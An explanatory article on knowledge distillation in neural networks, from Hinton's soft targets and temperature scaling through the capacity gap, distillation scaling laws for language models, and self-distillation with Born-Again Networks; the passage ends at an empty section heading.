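# Knowledge distillation, and learning from a version of oneself with more compute

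## Teachers, students and what a teacher can have more of

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually done because a large neural network, or an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), tends to give better answers than a small network but is slow and expensive to run for millions of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and used it to transfer what a large model or ensemble had learned to a network small enough to deploy. They built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed an ensemble into a single model.

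The same training step can use the student itself as the teacher, instead of a bigger network. The teacher then has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but spends more time on each problem. It might be a chess program that looks many moves ahead before it plays, or a language model that writes a hundred answers and returns the most common one. The model learns from a slower and better version of itself, but it is much less clear what it can gain that way, and for how long.

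### Scores, probabilities and the distance between them

A network that sorts photographs of animals first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores are 2.08 for dog, 1.39 for wolf, and 0.69 each for fox and cat. Their exponentials are roughly 8, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 16, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five to every score changes nothing, and a lead of 0.69 always means twice the probability. Hinton and colleagues also divide the scores by a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. A language model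 works the same way, but its possible answers are tokens (words or pieces of words). It picks one, appends it to the text and computes a new set of scores.

To train a student on such probabilities one needs a number for how far off it is. Cross-entropy supplies one. Write q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(a) log p(a)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss for an answer is one bit if the student gives it probability 1/2, two bits if 1/4 and three if 1/8, and each loss is weighted by the teacher's probability for that answer. Using the animal scores above as the teacher's, we can compare two students that are both wrong.

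| | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Cat | Cross-entropy with teacher | KL divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 bits | 0 |
| Student A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2.00 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Student B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2.25 bits | 0.50 bits |

The teacher's own figure, 1.75 bits, is its entropy, the uncertainty that remains even when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. No student can score lower. A student's cross-entropy exceeds the teacher's entropy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the relation as cross-entropy = entropy + KL. Since the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

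An ordinary label, "dog", would put all the weight on one answer. Both students give dog a probability of 1/4, so both would have a loss of two bits, even though one leans towards wolf and the other towards cat. The teacher's probabilities give the two students different losses.

The correction that follows is simple too. At a temperature of 1, the formula of Hinton and colleagues makes the slope of the cross-entropy for each score equal to the student's probability minus the teacher's. For student A that is −1/4 for dog, +1/4 for wolf and zero for the other two, so a training step pushes the dog score up, pushes the wolf score down and leaves fox and cat alone. (A real network shares weights between answers and between photographs, so no actual step is this clean.)

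KL is not symmetric. Measured from the teacher's side, as above, it mostly penalizes a student for giving too little probability to answers that the teacher rates as likely. The reverse, measured from the student's side, mostly penalizes probability placed on answers that the teacher rates as unlikely. A student too small to match its teacher exactly will therefore learn a different approximation depending on which direction is used.

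### Policies and values

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning (training by reward) is more convenient for systems that play games or write text. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it as π(a|s), for action a in state s. In chess, the state is the position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. A language model is therefore a policy, and cross-entropy and KL apply to policies just as they do to image classifiers.

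The value of a state is the average reward a player gets by following a given policy from that state on. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a value of 0.6 means six wins in ten. The value depends on the player as well as the position, so an endgame that a grandmaster always wins may have a low value for a beginner. Computing the true value is usually impossible, so programs estimate it, for example with a trained network or by playing many games to the end and averaging the results.

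### Two steps, and three ways to be ahead

Distillation takes two steps. First, someone runs the teacher on a set of inputs and records its outputs. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its outputs on those inputs are close to the recorded ones. Hinton and colleagues note that none of the inputs needs to be labelled with a correct answer. The recorded output can be a full set of probabilities or just text that the teacher wrote, which the student learns to predict token by token as though it were the right answer. Training on text works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

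This procedure does not depend on how the teacher is built. Hinton and colleagues suspected that people had been slow to explore the idea because they equated a network's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different form could have the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A network of a different size can learn this mapping, and the teacher that provides it can also be a committee of networks or a search program that uses a network.

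The teacher does have to be ahead of the student in some respect. The most familiar advantage is having more parameters (also called weights), because a larger network can hold more. The student is like a pocket guide compiled from a twenty-volume encyclopaedia. The guide has far less room, but it can still give the encyclopaedia's answers to the most common questions.

A teacher can also spend more computation on each problem than its student. A child who has not memorized 7 × 8 can add up seven eights on paper and get 56. The same child answering on the spot has the same knowledge but takes fewer steps.

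The remaining advantage a teacher can have is information. A schoolteacher with the answer book can mark algebra homework without being better at algebra than the best pupil in the class. Song and Zheng describe training methods in which a copy of the student sees a worked solution, a demonstration or feedback, and its predictions become the student's training targets. They call this information privileged because the student normally won't have it once deployed.

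In practice, a teacher usually has several of these advantages at once. A larger network also does more arithmetic per problem, and an ensemble of ten equal networks has ten times the parameters and ten times the computation of one. But the advantages can also occur separately, and the puzzling case is when the teacher and student have identical weights and inputs and differ only in the number of steps they take.

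A teacher can be too far ahead of its student. Song and Zheng report scaling experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who trained language models of various sizes on teachers of various strengths and measured how well the students predicted held-out text. With the student's size and training budget fixed, stronger teachers helped up to a point, beyond which they made the student worse. Training the student for longer changed which teacher was best. How much a student gains therefore depends on its own capacity to learn from the teacher as well as on the teacher's quality, at least for models learning general text prediction.

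### Amplification, amortisation and the loop

Amplification is any procedure that makes a model perform better by spending more computation per problem, without changing its weights. Examples include looking ahead in a game and taking a vote over many sampled answers. There is decent evidence that amplification works for language models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several such procedures on eight open models, from 7 to 235 billion parameters, over four sets of reasoning problems. For a given type of model, performance rose steadily with the computation allowed, provided the best procedure was used at each level. No single procedure was best in every case, and the result doesn't show that any particular one keeps improving with more computation.

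Amortisation does the reverse by training a model to give in one quick step a result that first took a lot of computation. Similarly, a child who has added up seven eights often enough simply knows that the answer is 56. The term came from accounting by way of statistics, where the long computation is inference, which means working out hidden causes from observations. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) defines amortised inference as the use of past inferences to support future ones. One trains a network to predict the result of the inference, so each new observation needs only a single pass through the network instead of its own separate calculation.

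Distillation can save a lot of computation. Suppose a teacher needs 1,000 passes through a network to solve a problem. Recording its answers to 10,000 problems takes ten million passes. If a student can then answer in one pass, a million later questions take a million passes, where the teacher would have needed a billion. Training the student also takes computation, but only once. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes the computation a language model does while answering as unamortised inference, because it is repeated for every query from every user.

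Replacing a calculation that improves its answer step by step with a single step from input to output usually introduces an error, called the amortisation gap, though the single step can be exact in special cases such as a linear model. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) makes this comparison in a discussion of how brains and machines recognise what they see. Mistakes on different problems also stop being independent, because a single network now answers every question and a bad shortcut affects all the problems that share it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) cites some evidence of this in humans from Gershman and Goodman (2014), who found that people's answers to different problems were correlated, as one would expect if they were reusing earlier computations.

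Put the two movements together and they form a loop. Start with a model M₀. Amplify it, and use the slower, better system as a teacher. Train a student, M₁, to match that teacher in a single step. Then amplify M₁, which makes a new teacher, and train M₂:

Mₜ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(Mₜ))

Anthony and colleagues compare this to how people get good at board games. Players use intuition to choose which moves to study, long study corrects their intuition, and better intuition makes further study more productive. They also say that the pace of improvement depends on how far the amplified teacher is ahead of the current student and how much of that lead the next student picks up. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 60% when it can vote over many attempts. A student that learns from the votes might reach 55%. Voting might then raise the student's score to 70% or only to 56%, and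 the loop itself cannot guarantee the larger gain.

### Why it looks as if this cannot work

There is a theorem that seems to rule the whole thing out. Let W be whatever one wants to know about the world, X the data one has collected, and Y anything made from X by any kind of processing. The data processing inequality, in the notation of Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, is

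I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about the world.

Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A friend hears the report and repeats it, also accurately nine times in ten, and the second-hand version carries about 0.32 bits. A friend who made no mistakes would have kept the full 0.53 bits, but no amount of thought could have increased that amount.

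The proof is short. Count what X and Y together say about W in two ways:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W for somebody who already has X. It is zero because Y was made from X and nothing else that bears on W. The last term, I(W;X|Y), cannot be negative, so I(W;Y) cannot exceed I(W;X).

The same reasoning applies to a model that teaches itself. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes a chain in which the world shaped the current model, the current model writes the training data, and the training data shape the next model. If no other information enters the chain, the next model can contain at most as much information about the world as the current one. Random sampling does not help, because the randomness contains no information about the world. Amplification does not appear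 to help either, because a hundred sampled answers all come from the same weights, and voting only processes those answers further. Li and colleagues expect real loops to lose a little information each round, because samples are finite and training is imperfect.

They describe a case from their own ongoing work. A judge model had to infer what a good reply would require in a conversation, then decide whether a given reply met those standards. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it was rejecting nearly everything, although the replies it judged had not changed. They give no figures, and a falling acceptance rate does not measure lost information, but this is the sort of drift one would expect from the argument.

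But some self-teaching has plainly worked. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess without seeing a single human game. It started with the rules, which fit on a page or two, and a short training algorithm. Finzi and colleagues point out that it learned openings, tactics, long-range strategy and how much each piece is worth in different positions, and that storing all this takes megabytes of weights. The rules determine the outcome of every chess position under best play. In Shannon's sense, anyone who has the rules therefore has all the information about who should win, and thousands of hours of computation cannot have added to it. Yet AlphaZero went from moving more or less at random to playing better than any human.

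## Hinton's distillation: a small network learns from a large one

A large network can teach a small one without violating the data processing inequality, because the student only has to pick up some of what the teacher has already learned from its training data. The early work dealt with the more practical problem of choosing which of the teacher's outputs the student should copy.

### Copying an ensemble's scores

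In the mid-2000s, the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large and slow for a search engine, a pocket organiser or a hearing aid. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained one small model on the ensemble's predictions. FastML's *Geoff Hinton's dark knowledge* quotes Caruana as claiming that the compressed models could be 1,000 times smaller and faster with little or no loss of accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) is otherwise sceptical, but it credits the method with producing single networks that matched or beat the ensembles they came from.

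According to Hinton and colleagues, Caruana's group used the teacher's logits (raw scores) as the student's targets. Training minimised the squared difference between the teacher's scores and the student's. If the teacher's scores for three answers are 8, 4 and 0 and the student's are 7, 4 and 1, the penalty is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. An error on the least likely answer adds as much to the penalty as an equal error on the most likely one.

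It may seem odd to care about the least likely answer at all. But the 2015 paper depends on it.

### Why wrong answers are worth copying

A good image classifier shown a BMW gives almost all its probability to the right answer, a tiny amount to "garbage truck", and far less to "carrot". The ratio between the two wrong answers' probabilities reflects something the network has learned about what vehicles look like. An ordinary label leaves this information out because it treats both answers as equally wrong.

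Hinton and colleagues' second example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. It might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, these probabilities might be reversed. Both images have the same label, but the teacher's output shows which one looks more like a 3. Cho and Hariharan (2019) note in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* that if several classes get a high probability, the image probably lies near the border between them.

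Training makes a classifier fit the examples it is shown, but its users want correct answers on new ones. Nobody has labels for the right way to generalise. A large network that already generalises well can supply something close to them, because its full output on each image reflects how it would treat similar images.

Unfortunately, cross-entropy weights each answer by the teacher's probability for it. Suppose the teacher gives "3" a probability of one in a million and the student gives it one in a billion. The student is off by a factor of 1,000, but the mistake adds only about 0.00001 bits to its loss, so training would hardly correct it. Matching the logits was one way around this problem, and Hinton and colleagues found a more general one.

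### Temperature

They raised the temperature T in the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

In this example, the teacher's scores, v, are 8 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. A real network's scores would be much farther apart.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| T = 4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The order is the same at both temperatures. The two wrong answers share less than 2% of the probability at T = 1 and a third of it at T = 4, so a student that gets them the wrong way round has a noticeable loss at T = 4. But the higher temperature also shrinks the ratios. The garbage truck is about 55 times as likely as the carrot at T = 1 and only 2.7 times as likely at T = 4.

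The student's scores go through the same high temperature during training. Afterwards the temperature returns to 1, and the student gives ordinary, confident predictions.

When correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add them as a second part of the loss:

Loss = λ · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q′)

The first part is the cross-entropy between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's softened probabilities q. The second is the cross-entropy between the label y and the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, written q′. (The letters follow the 2015 paper, so p now refers to the teacher and q to the student.) λ sets the balance between the two parts, and the best results generally came with a considerably lower weight on the labels. A small student can't match every soft target exactly, and the label pushes its errors towards the right answer.

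### Where the T² comes from

The factor T² looks arbitrary, but it follows from the slope of the loss. Training changes each of the student's scores zᵢ in proportion to that slope. For the soft part of the loss,

C = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, where log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Differentiating with respect to zᵢ gives −pᵢ/T from the first term. The second term gives qᵢ/T, because the teacher's probabilities add up to 1. Together:

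∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Now let T be large compared with the scores. For a small number x, exp(x) is roughly 1 + x, so with N possible answers

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

and likewise for pᵢ with the teacher's scores. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so we may shift both sets of scores until each averages zero. The sums in the denominators then vanish, and

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

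Apart from the constant 1/(N T²), this is the slope of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the logits. At very high temperatures, distillation therefore becomes logit matching.

The formula also shows why the soft part of the loss needs a weight of T². One factor of 1/T appears because the loss depends on the scores only after they are divided by T. The other appears because a high temperature flattens both distributions and brings them closer together. Without the weight, raising T from 2 to 20 would reduce the soft targets' influence by a factor of about 100 without changing the labels' influence. The weight keeps the balance between the two roughly constant, so an experimenter can try several temperatures without finding a new λ for each.

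A student might confuse the two wrong answers, giving scores of 8 to BMW, 0 to garbage truck and 4 to carrot. The soft targets reveal this confusion, which a label would not. The table gives the resulting slope for the garbage truck's score.

| Temperature | Student's probability minus teacher's | Slope (divided by T) | Slope × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.018 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| 4 | −0.155 | −0.039 | −0.62 |
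| 20 | −0.060 | −0.003 | −1.19 |
| Limit for very large T | | | −1.33 |

The correction is weak at T = 1. With the T² weighting, it is about 35 times stronger at T = 4 and close to the logit-matching limit of −4/3 at T = 20.

In experiments by Hinton and colleagues, the best temperature depended on the student's size. Lower temperatures give little weight to answers with very negative scores. This might help, since the teacher's own training hardly constrained those scores and they may be mostly noise, but it might also discard useful information. On handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. A very small student apparently does better if it doesn't use its limited capacity to match the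 teacher's scores for the least likely answers.

### Digits, including one the student never saw

The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Hinton and colleagues trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and shifted the training images by up to two pixels in each direction. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained on the labels without dropout or shifted images, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

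Distillation thus closed about nine tenths of the gap. The student's training images included no shifted copies, so any benefit from the teacher's training on shifted digits must have come through the soft targets. The comparison slightly favors distillation, though, because the small network that made 146 errors was trained with no protection against overfitting. Dropout and shifted images might have removed some of those errors without a teacher.

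Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, of which 133 were on the 1,010 threes, so it still recognised most examples of a digit missing from its training images. The student adds a fixed amount, called a bias, to each answer's score, and most of the errors occurred because the bias it had learned for 3 was much too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 reduced total errors to 109, of which only 14 were on threes, so the student got 98.6% of the threes right.

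They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated. But a single number can't encode the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned that from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to various 2s, 5s and 8s. In a harder version of the experiment, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but lowering the biases for 7 and 8 cut this to 13.2%, even though the student had never seen the other eight digits.

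### Speech, and what 3% of the data can do

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a toy problem, and also on a speech recogniser, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search. Its network had 85 million parameters and assigned each short slice of sound to one of 14,000 categories. They trained it on about 2,000 hours of English speech, or roughly 700 million examples. Its frame accuracy, the share of slices it assigned to the right category, was 58.9%.

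They then trained ten copies of this network from different random starting weights. The averaged predictions of the ten reached 61.1%. One network of the original size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%, so it kept more than 80% of the improvement while needing a tenth of the computation to run. In the complete system, the ensemble and the distilled network each lowered the error rate for whole words slightly, from 10.9% to 10.7%.

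In another experiment, they gave the same network only 3% of the training data, about 20 million examples.

| Training data | Targets | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Labels | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | Labels | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft targets | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With labels alone, the network memorised its few examples and did badly on new ones. Its accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so Hinton and colleagues stopped the training at the peak. With soft targets, its accuracy levelled off at 57.0%.

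The soft targets came from a model trained on all the data, so the student could learn from them what the teacher had learned from the other 97%. A label that picks one of 14,000 categories contains at most 13.8 bits, but a soft target can carry much more because it is a list of 14,000 numbers.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data much more systematically, mostly with students built to the same design as their teachers. On one dataset, CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, a student trained on all the teacher's data reached 74.4% accuracy from labels alone, and distillation added 2.1 percentage points. With a tenth of the data, the student reached 35.4% from labels alone, and distillation added 25.5 points.

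They used the same set-up to test a rival explanation, that soft targets work because any softening stops a network from becoming overconfident, whichever wrong answers get the probability. They tried label smoothing, which takes ordinary labels and spreads a little probability evenly over all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 it added about half a point whatever the amount of data. They also replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single top answer, which consistently reduced the benefit. So Hinton's explanation, that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers matter, holds up well, at least for images.

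The explanation may be different for text. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled image classifiers represented images internally much as their teachers did, even though they had only seen the teachers' outputs. Among language models, the distilled students' internal representations were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained on plain text. Distillation also didn't always save computation, even when it needed less data, because the teacher has to process every example too. In two of three language-model set-ups, this made distillation less efficient overall than ordinary training.

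### Do students really copy their teachers?

"Distilling the knowledge" suggests that the student gives the teacher's answers, but accuracy alone can't show whether it does. Two classifiers that are each right on 75% of images might agree on as few as half of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore measured agreement directly. They call it fidelity and distinguish it from generalisation, which is how well the student does on new data.

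Fidelity was surprisingly low. In one experiment, the teacher was a group of five networks of a standard type (ResNet-56), and the student was a single ResNet-56. With ordinary training, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on 84.5% of CIFAR-100 test images. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images, but the best raised agreement only to 86%. Students distilled from a completely different teacher often agreed with this teacher almost as much, so a good part of the 86% arises because decent classifiers tend to be right about the same images.

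A lack of capacity can't explain the result, because agreement was also low when a single network taught another of identical design. A lack of examples didn't seem to be the cause either, since adding more helped only slightly. The student didn't fully match its teacher even on the images it had trained on. With heavy variation of those images, agreement on them dropped to between 80% and 90%, and in one case to 60%.

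Stanton and colleagues traced this to the training process. They used a smaller network, ResNet-20, as both teacher and student, so a perfect solution existed in the teacher's own weights. A student that started from random weights agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the blend, the student still got stuck at a poor solution, but at three eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Training could find the perfect copy only if it started close enough to the teacher's weights, which nobody can arrange in practice for a student with a different design.

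Distillation can copy a network's behaviour almost perfectly on an easy problem, but it falls short of this on harder, more realistic ones. When a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits taught another of the same design, with enough extra images for the student to train on, the two agreed on over 99% of test images.

How much this matters depends on what the student is for. Someone who only wants accuracy may not mind, and a student that copied its teacher perfectly could never surpass it. But a hospital that replaces a well-tested large model with a distilled one would want to know that the small model makes the same decisions, and good average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Even for accuracy, closer copying should help when the teacher is much better than the student. Stanton and colleagues saw this with an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, although the most faithful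 student in their experiments was not always the most accurate.

Lanzillotta and colleagues later found a firmer link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its gain from distillation. Across several datasets and amounts of data, the students that agreed most with their teachers generally gained most, though none agreed completely. They conclude that alignment with the teacher accounts for most of the gain and that perfect alignment is unnecessary. This seems the better reading of the evidence as a whole. Still, agreement and gain do not always go together, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a student can get closer to its teacher without getting better at the task.

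### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

Besides low fidelity, a second obstacle is that a teacher can be too strong for its student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan observed this in image classifiers and reduced it by stopping the teacher's training early. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) instead distilled the large network into a medium-sized one, then distilled that into the small one. Both methods give the student a teacher that is easier to imitate but less accurate.

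*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple mathematical model of what goes wrong. The function to be learned is a sum of independent components. A larger teacher can represent more of these components, but the sum of their squared strengths in the teacher is limited. The student can represent only the first few components.

Suppose there are four components, each with a true strength of 1, and the squares of the strengths a model assigns them can sum to at most 2. A teacher that can represent only two components gives both their full strength. Its squared error is 2, one for each missing component. A student limited to the same two copies them exactly and also has an error of 2. A teacher that can represent all four has to give each a strength of about 0.71 to stay within the limit. Its error is only about 0.34, so it is a much better model. But its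 student can still copy only the first two components, now at 0.71 instead of 1, so the student's error rises to about 2.17. The student does worse because the better teacher weakens the two components it can learn to make room for the other two.

Real networks don't have a budget quite like this, but Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained on an artificial task that mixed easy and hard cases. As they made the teacher wider, a student of fixed width improved and then got worse. The same happened when they kept the teacher's width fixed and trained it on more data. So a teacher can become too strong for its student just by learning the problem more completely, even without more parameters.

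*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a simple two-class problem. In that problem, the training examples determine which part of the teacher's knowledge is revealed, and a low-capacity student learns only what it can represent. Examples that reveal the teacher's most advanced knowledge can therefore fail to help such a student.

All this concerns students that learn from full probability distributions, but many language models now learn from text that a teacher has written, including its step-by-step reasoning. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cautions that explanations of the gap for soft targets don't necessarily apply to this kind of training. Other researchers have reported a gap there too. The paper doesn't dispute that it exists, but questions whether the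 usual evaluations show how much it matters in practice.

### When distilling is worth the computation

Hinton's experiments compared a distilled network with a network of the same size trained on labels, without counting the computation the teacher required. A comparison that gives both methods the same total computation is more useful to a company about to spend millions on training a language model.

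Busbridge and colleagues made this comparison with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured each model's loss, its cross-entropy on held-out text, and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L(student) = L(teacher) + F · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer, and a student with unlimited parameters and tokens would match the teacher exactly. F depends on how good the teacher is and how good the student would have become through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. When the teacher improves, the first term falls but the teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate. The capacity gap begins where the second effect outweighs the first. The formula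 matched the measurements to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss, and takes less compute to run.

Distillation can take much more computation than training the student alone. By a common rule of thumb, running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on the token takes about six. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If a teacher with 7 billion parameters has to supply probabilities for all those tokens, that takes another 14 × 10²⁰. Training the teacher on 140 billion tokens takes about 59 × 10²⁰. The total is about 13 times the computation needed to train the student alone, enough to train it without a teacher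 on 1.3 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training is better than distillation when only one student is needed and no teacher exists yet. Distillation is better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a whole family of students. The student's training budget must also be below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training matches distillation and usually beats it. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model the student's size allows, while distillation does so only if the teacher is ideal for that student.

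At least in language modelling, distillation helps a small network learn sooner or with less data, but doesn't give it abilities it could never have acquired otherwise. The 2015 speech experiment fits this, since soft targets were most impressive there when the student had 3% of the data.

Some of these findings conflict with earlier work on images. Beyer and colleagues (2022) had concluded that distillation works best when the student trains for a very long time. Busbridge and colleagues found that longer training did improve the student but made distillation less attractive compared with ordinary training. They don't know why the results differ. One possible reason is that image experiments go through the same limited data many times, while their language models mostly saw new text. They suggest this could also explain why their best temperature was 1, which means that the softening that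 was so important in 2015 brought no benefit. Softening may also be less necessary because many different words can plausibly follow a given sentence, so a language model's probabilities are already fairly soft.

The experiments by Busbridge and colleagues were limited to models trained on one collection of English web text, with students that copied full probability distributions. The researchers expect similar behaviour when students learn from text written by a teacher, but they did not test it.

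### Weaker teachers and narrower tests

In some of these experiments the student ended up better than its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested a range of teacher-student pairings in language-model pretraining and found that weaker teachers can help stronger students. According to the summary in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), even small or undertrained teachers improved larger students, while the gains from stronger teachers levelled off or reversed. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation transfers knowledge from a model that has more to one that has less.

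One proposed explanation for why distillation works is that the teacher reduces noise. A text contains only the one word its author wrote at each point, while a teacher, even a mediocre one, supplies probabilities for other words that could have followed. The student therefore learns from an approximation of the full distribution instead of a single sample from it. Busbridge and colleagues list this idea, from Menon and colleagues (2020), among several explanations and note that researchers have not agreed on one.

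*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* also found different patterns for different types of evaluation, so a single measure of loss may not be enough to choose a teacher. For example, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) used a student language model that had been cut down to half the teacher's size. Before distillation, the student scored 40.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When it learned only the teacher's direct answers for one specialised task, it lost more general knowledge as the amount of training data increased. When it also learned from the teacher's written reasoning, it recovered some of the general knowledge that the cutting had removed, presumably because the reasoning exposed it to far more of what the teacher knew than the answers did.

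These comparisons also depend on a supply of fresh text. Ordinary training overtakes distillation when there is always more text to train on, but a developer who has run out of suitable text can't use extra computation that way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied language models with limited data and found that distillation from a teacher no larger than the student, done correctly, could still improve on ordinary training that was carefully tuned to limit overfitting.

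## A student the same size as its teacher

Distillation can help even when the student is the same size as its teacher. In self-distillation, the two networks also have the same design and usually train on the same data. The teacher has no extra parameters, does no extra computation per question and has no answers to consult. Even so, the student often ends up more accurate than its teacher.

### Born-Again Networks

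Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) set out the basic procedure in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained a network on the labels in the usual way. They then trained a second network, with the same design but different random starting weights, to match the first network's output probabilities, with or without the labels as a second target. This student could then teach another network, and so on for several generations. They left the temperature at 1.

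Most of their experiments used DenseNets, image classifiers in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 test images that each network misclassified. The last two columns show results from control experiments.

| Parameters | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and labels | Student, scrambled outputs | Student, reweighted labels |
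|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Students that learned only from the teacher's outputs beat their teachers by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The smallest student nearly matched the largest teacher, despite having an eighth as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, only five of eight students beat their teachers, and the other three did slightly worse.

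Furlanello and colleagues also trained two small language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity (2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits), where lower is better. Perplexity fell from 80.05 to 76.97 for one student and from 71.87 to 68.56 for the other. The students improved only when they learned from the actual text as well as from the teacher. One possible reason is that the image teachers had fitted their training labels almost perfectly, so their outputs already contained the labels, while the language-model teachers were far from fitting theirs.

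Further generations brought inconsistent gains. The 22.4-million-parameter DenseNet's error fell from 17.16% to 16.26% in the first generation, then rose to 16.30% in the second and fell to 15.50% in the third. The 16.1-million-parameter DenseNet's error reached 16.44% in the second generation, then rose to 16.72%.

### Scrambling the wrong answers

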